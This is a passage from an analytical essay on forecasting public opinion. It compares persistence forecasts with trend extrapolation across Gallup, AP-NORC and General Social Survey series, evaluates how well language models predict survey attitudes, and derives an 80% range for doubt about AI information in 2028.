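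Cotra expected AI's net favourability to be +4 at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of −10 and an 80th of +8. That estimate started from a different poll, in which optimism about AI exceeded pessimism by about 4 points, and Cotra tied the forecast to a poll with similar methods. Roser's surveys therefore don't prove the forecast wrong, but they show how much a forecast of "opinion of AI" depends on the questionnaire.

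In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* gave a 33% chance that at least 13% of Americans would say AI does more good than harm. The most recent figure at the time was 12%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put it at 9%. The traders correctly thought an increase was less likely than not, but there were only about a dozen of them, and one yes-or-no result can't show whether 33% was a good estimate.

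Gallup's other figures better illustrate how a trend can reverse. The share of people who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Extending the decline would have given a 2026 forecast of about 26% or 27%, which is 12 or 13 points too low. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change from 2025, would also have been poor, but its error would have been smaller, at 8 points.

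### Language models as forecasters

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about past polls, so they might forecast attitudes better than a simple rule. In one test, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI used the General Social Survey's results up to 2010 on 16 attitudes to predict the results for 2024. Its predictions were off by 6.4 points on average, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figures.

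The comparison is unfair to the persistence forecast, which did not use survey results from 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018. Those results may have been in the model's training text, which ran to September 2021. For five of the 16 attitudes, repeating the 2018 result would have given an average error of 4.6 points, compared with 9.8 for the model. The model may not have retained or used the survey results, but anyone making a forecast in 2021 would have looked them up, and persistence would then have been more accurate on these five attitudes.

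The test's write-up also counts 15 of 16 directions of change as correct, but its table shows 14. One of the two failures was the share of Americans who call themselves liberal, which was the same in 2010 and 2024, so there was no direction to predict. The other was opposition to the death penalty, which the model expected to fall from 32% to 30% but which rose to 40%. The model generally predicted too little change. For example, it predicted that support for abortion for any reason would rise from 44% to 46%, but it rose to 60%.

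A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, before the 2024 interviews began. Given earlier results up to 2021, it predicted that 69% of Americans would see nothing wrong with same-sex relations in 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 55%. Acceptance had risen from 13% in 1990 to 62% in 2021, and the model continued the rise. Extending a straight line from 2010 to 2021 gives about 67%, so the model's extensive training text did not help it improve on simple extrapolation. Repeating the 2021 figure would have missed by 7 points instead of 14.

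Its other interval also missed. It forecast 73% support for legal marijuana, with a range of 70% to 76%, and the result was 68.5%. Two questions are too few to measure how often such intervals miss, but the test also covered ranges for 17 attitudes. The 50% ranges contained 47% of the results, about as expected, but the 80% ranges contained only 59%, or 10 of 17. If each 80% range had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the attitudes were independent, 10 or fewer hits would happen about 4% of the time.

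Small misses were about as common as GPT-4o's ranges implied, but large ones were much more common. This happens when a forecaster allows enough for ordinary variation but too little for reversals. If errors follow a bell curve, the 80% ranges would have had to be about 55% wider to contain 80% of results. The test's correction widened them by 21%, but that figure was calculated from the same 2024 results, so it hasn't been tested on new data. Even the corrected range for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2030 is 57% to 75%, entirely above the 2024 result.

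Part of the reversal may reflect a change in survey method rather than in opinion. The General Social Survey interviewed people mainly face to face until the pandemic, used a mixture of methods in 2021 and then moved mostly online, where people may be franker about sensitive subjects. But a forecaster is trying to predict the published figure, so the forecast error should include the effects of changes in method as well as changes in opinion.

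### Newer models and past change

GPT-4o is now old, and stronger models might forecast better. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a task that should be easier than forecasting. They asked the models to estimate how people in 40 countries had answered questions on religion, authority, tolerance and similar values in World Values Survey rounds from about 1999 to 2023.

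All four models placed countries close to their latest survey results. But when the question didn't mention a year, their answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured only about half of the movement, with results ranging from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen. In the four countries where values had barely changed, the models' answers showed some movement that had not occurred.

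The models were worst at reversals. Values had clearly reversed direction in six countries, and the four models reproduced the reversal adequately in four of the 24 cases. Naming the year of the latest survey didn't bring their answers closer to that year's results.

These were questions about published history, so the answers could in principle have been in a model's training data. These models would also be hard to use for forecasting trust in AI, because they tend to describe opinion as it stood several years earlier, and the public has used chatbots for only four years. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) also lists simulating studies that follow people over time as an unsolved problem.

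Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained language models on 68,846 Americans' answers to the General Social Survey. When they hid all of one year's answers to a question, the best model's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true national percentages. For questions the model had never seen anyone answer, the correlation fell to about 0.67, and only about 12% of the estimates were within 3 points of the true percentage.

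Filling a gap is easier than forecasting, though, because the model can use surveys from both before and after the missing year. A high correlation across thousands of questions is also weak evidence that a model can predict change. Views held by 90% of people usually stay popular and views held by 10% usually stay unpopular, so repeating old results would also give a high correlation. In Page and Shapiro's data, repeating a poll from weeks or months before would have given a correlation of about 0.92.

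*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes a method closer to forecasting. It trains a model on successive rounds of a survey to predict a group's next answers from its previous ones. The model could match a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, by copying the previous answers, so its value depends on how much it improves on that forecast.

### Persistence against a trend

The polls already described allow a small test of the most important choice in forecasting 2028, whether to repeat the latest result or extend a straight line through the last two. For each series below, the forecaster has two earlier results.

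| Series | Earlier results | Next result | Miss by persistence | Miss by a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC: doubts AI information | 61% (2023), 64% (2024) | 49% (2026) | 15 | 23 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | 8 | 12.5 |
| Gallup: the same, ages 18 to 29 | 30% (2023), 36% (2025) | 47% (2026) | 11 | 8 |
| General Social Survey: same-sex relations not wrong | 57% (2018), 62% (2021) | 55% (2024) | 7 | 12 |
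| Premarital sex not wrong | 62%, 66% | 65% | 1 | 5 |
| Too little spending on racial issues | 56%, 52% | 51% | 1 | 3 |
| Abortion for any reason | 50%, 56% | 60% | 4 | 2 |
| Favours gun permits | 72%, 67% | 70% | 3 | 8 |
| Opposes the death penalty | 37%, 44% | 40% | 4 | 11 |
| **Average** | | | **6** | **9** |

Persistence was closer than the line on seven of the nine series. Averaging the two forecasts gives a typical error of about 7 points, better than the line but worse than persistence alone. The cases overlap, since young adults are part of Gallup's whole sample and six of the series come from one survey. That survey's move away from face-to-face interviews between 2018 and 2021 also makes the lines for those six look worse than they otherwise would.

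Trends matter when opinion keeps moving the same way for a decade or more. A forecast that repeated the 2010 results of the General Social Survey missed the 2024 results by 9.2 points. Support for legal marijuana alone rose by 20 points in that time. Extending the trend also worked better than repeating the last result for young adults, who grew more negative about AI two years in a row. In a two-year forecast, the latest result deserves more weight than the trend, but the trend should still count.

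If it gets two-thirds of the weight and the forecast built from components gets one-third, the combined forecast for doubt about AI information in August 2028 is 47%, compared with 43% from the component forecast alone. The weights are a judgment, but an equal split would give 46%, so the exact choice makes little difference.

The width of the range matters more. The forecast built from components had a range of 11 points either way, and widening it by 55%, as GPT-4o's 80% ranges needed, gives 17 points. The persistence misses in the table suggest a similar width. Their standard deviation around zero is 7.5 points, and twice that is 15, or 12 without AP-NORC's unusually large miss.

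A reasonable range for 2028 is therefore about 30% to 64%. Unlike the original range of 32% to 54%, it contains the results of all the methods compared earlier, including the three-poll average of 58%. Doubt could rise or fall within this range, although a fall remains slightly more likely on these assumptions.

A single poll in 2028 can't show whether this range was the right width, because even a range that is much too narrow will contain the result fairly often. Detecting that 80% ranges contain only 60% of results would take about 25 independent forecasts. Forecasters could get some of these from AP-NORC's other questions if they published their ranges before each poll, but answers from the same respondents tend to move together, so 25 such questions would provide less evidence than 25 independent forecasts.
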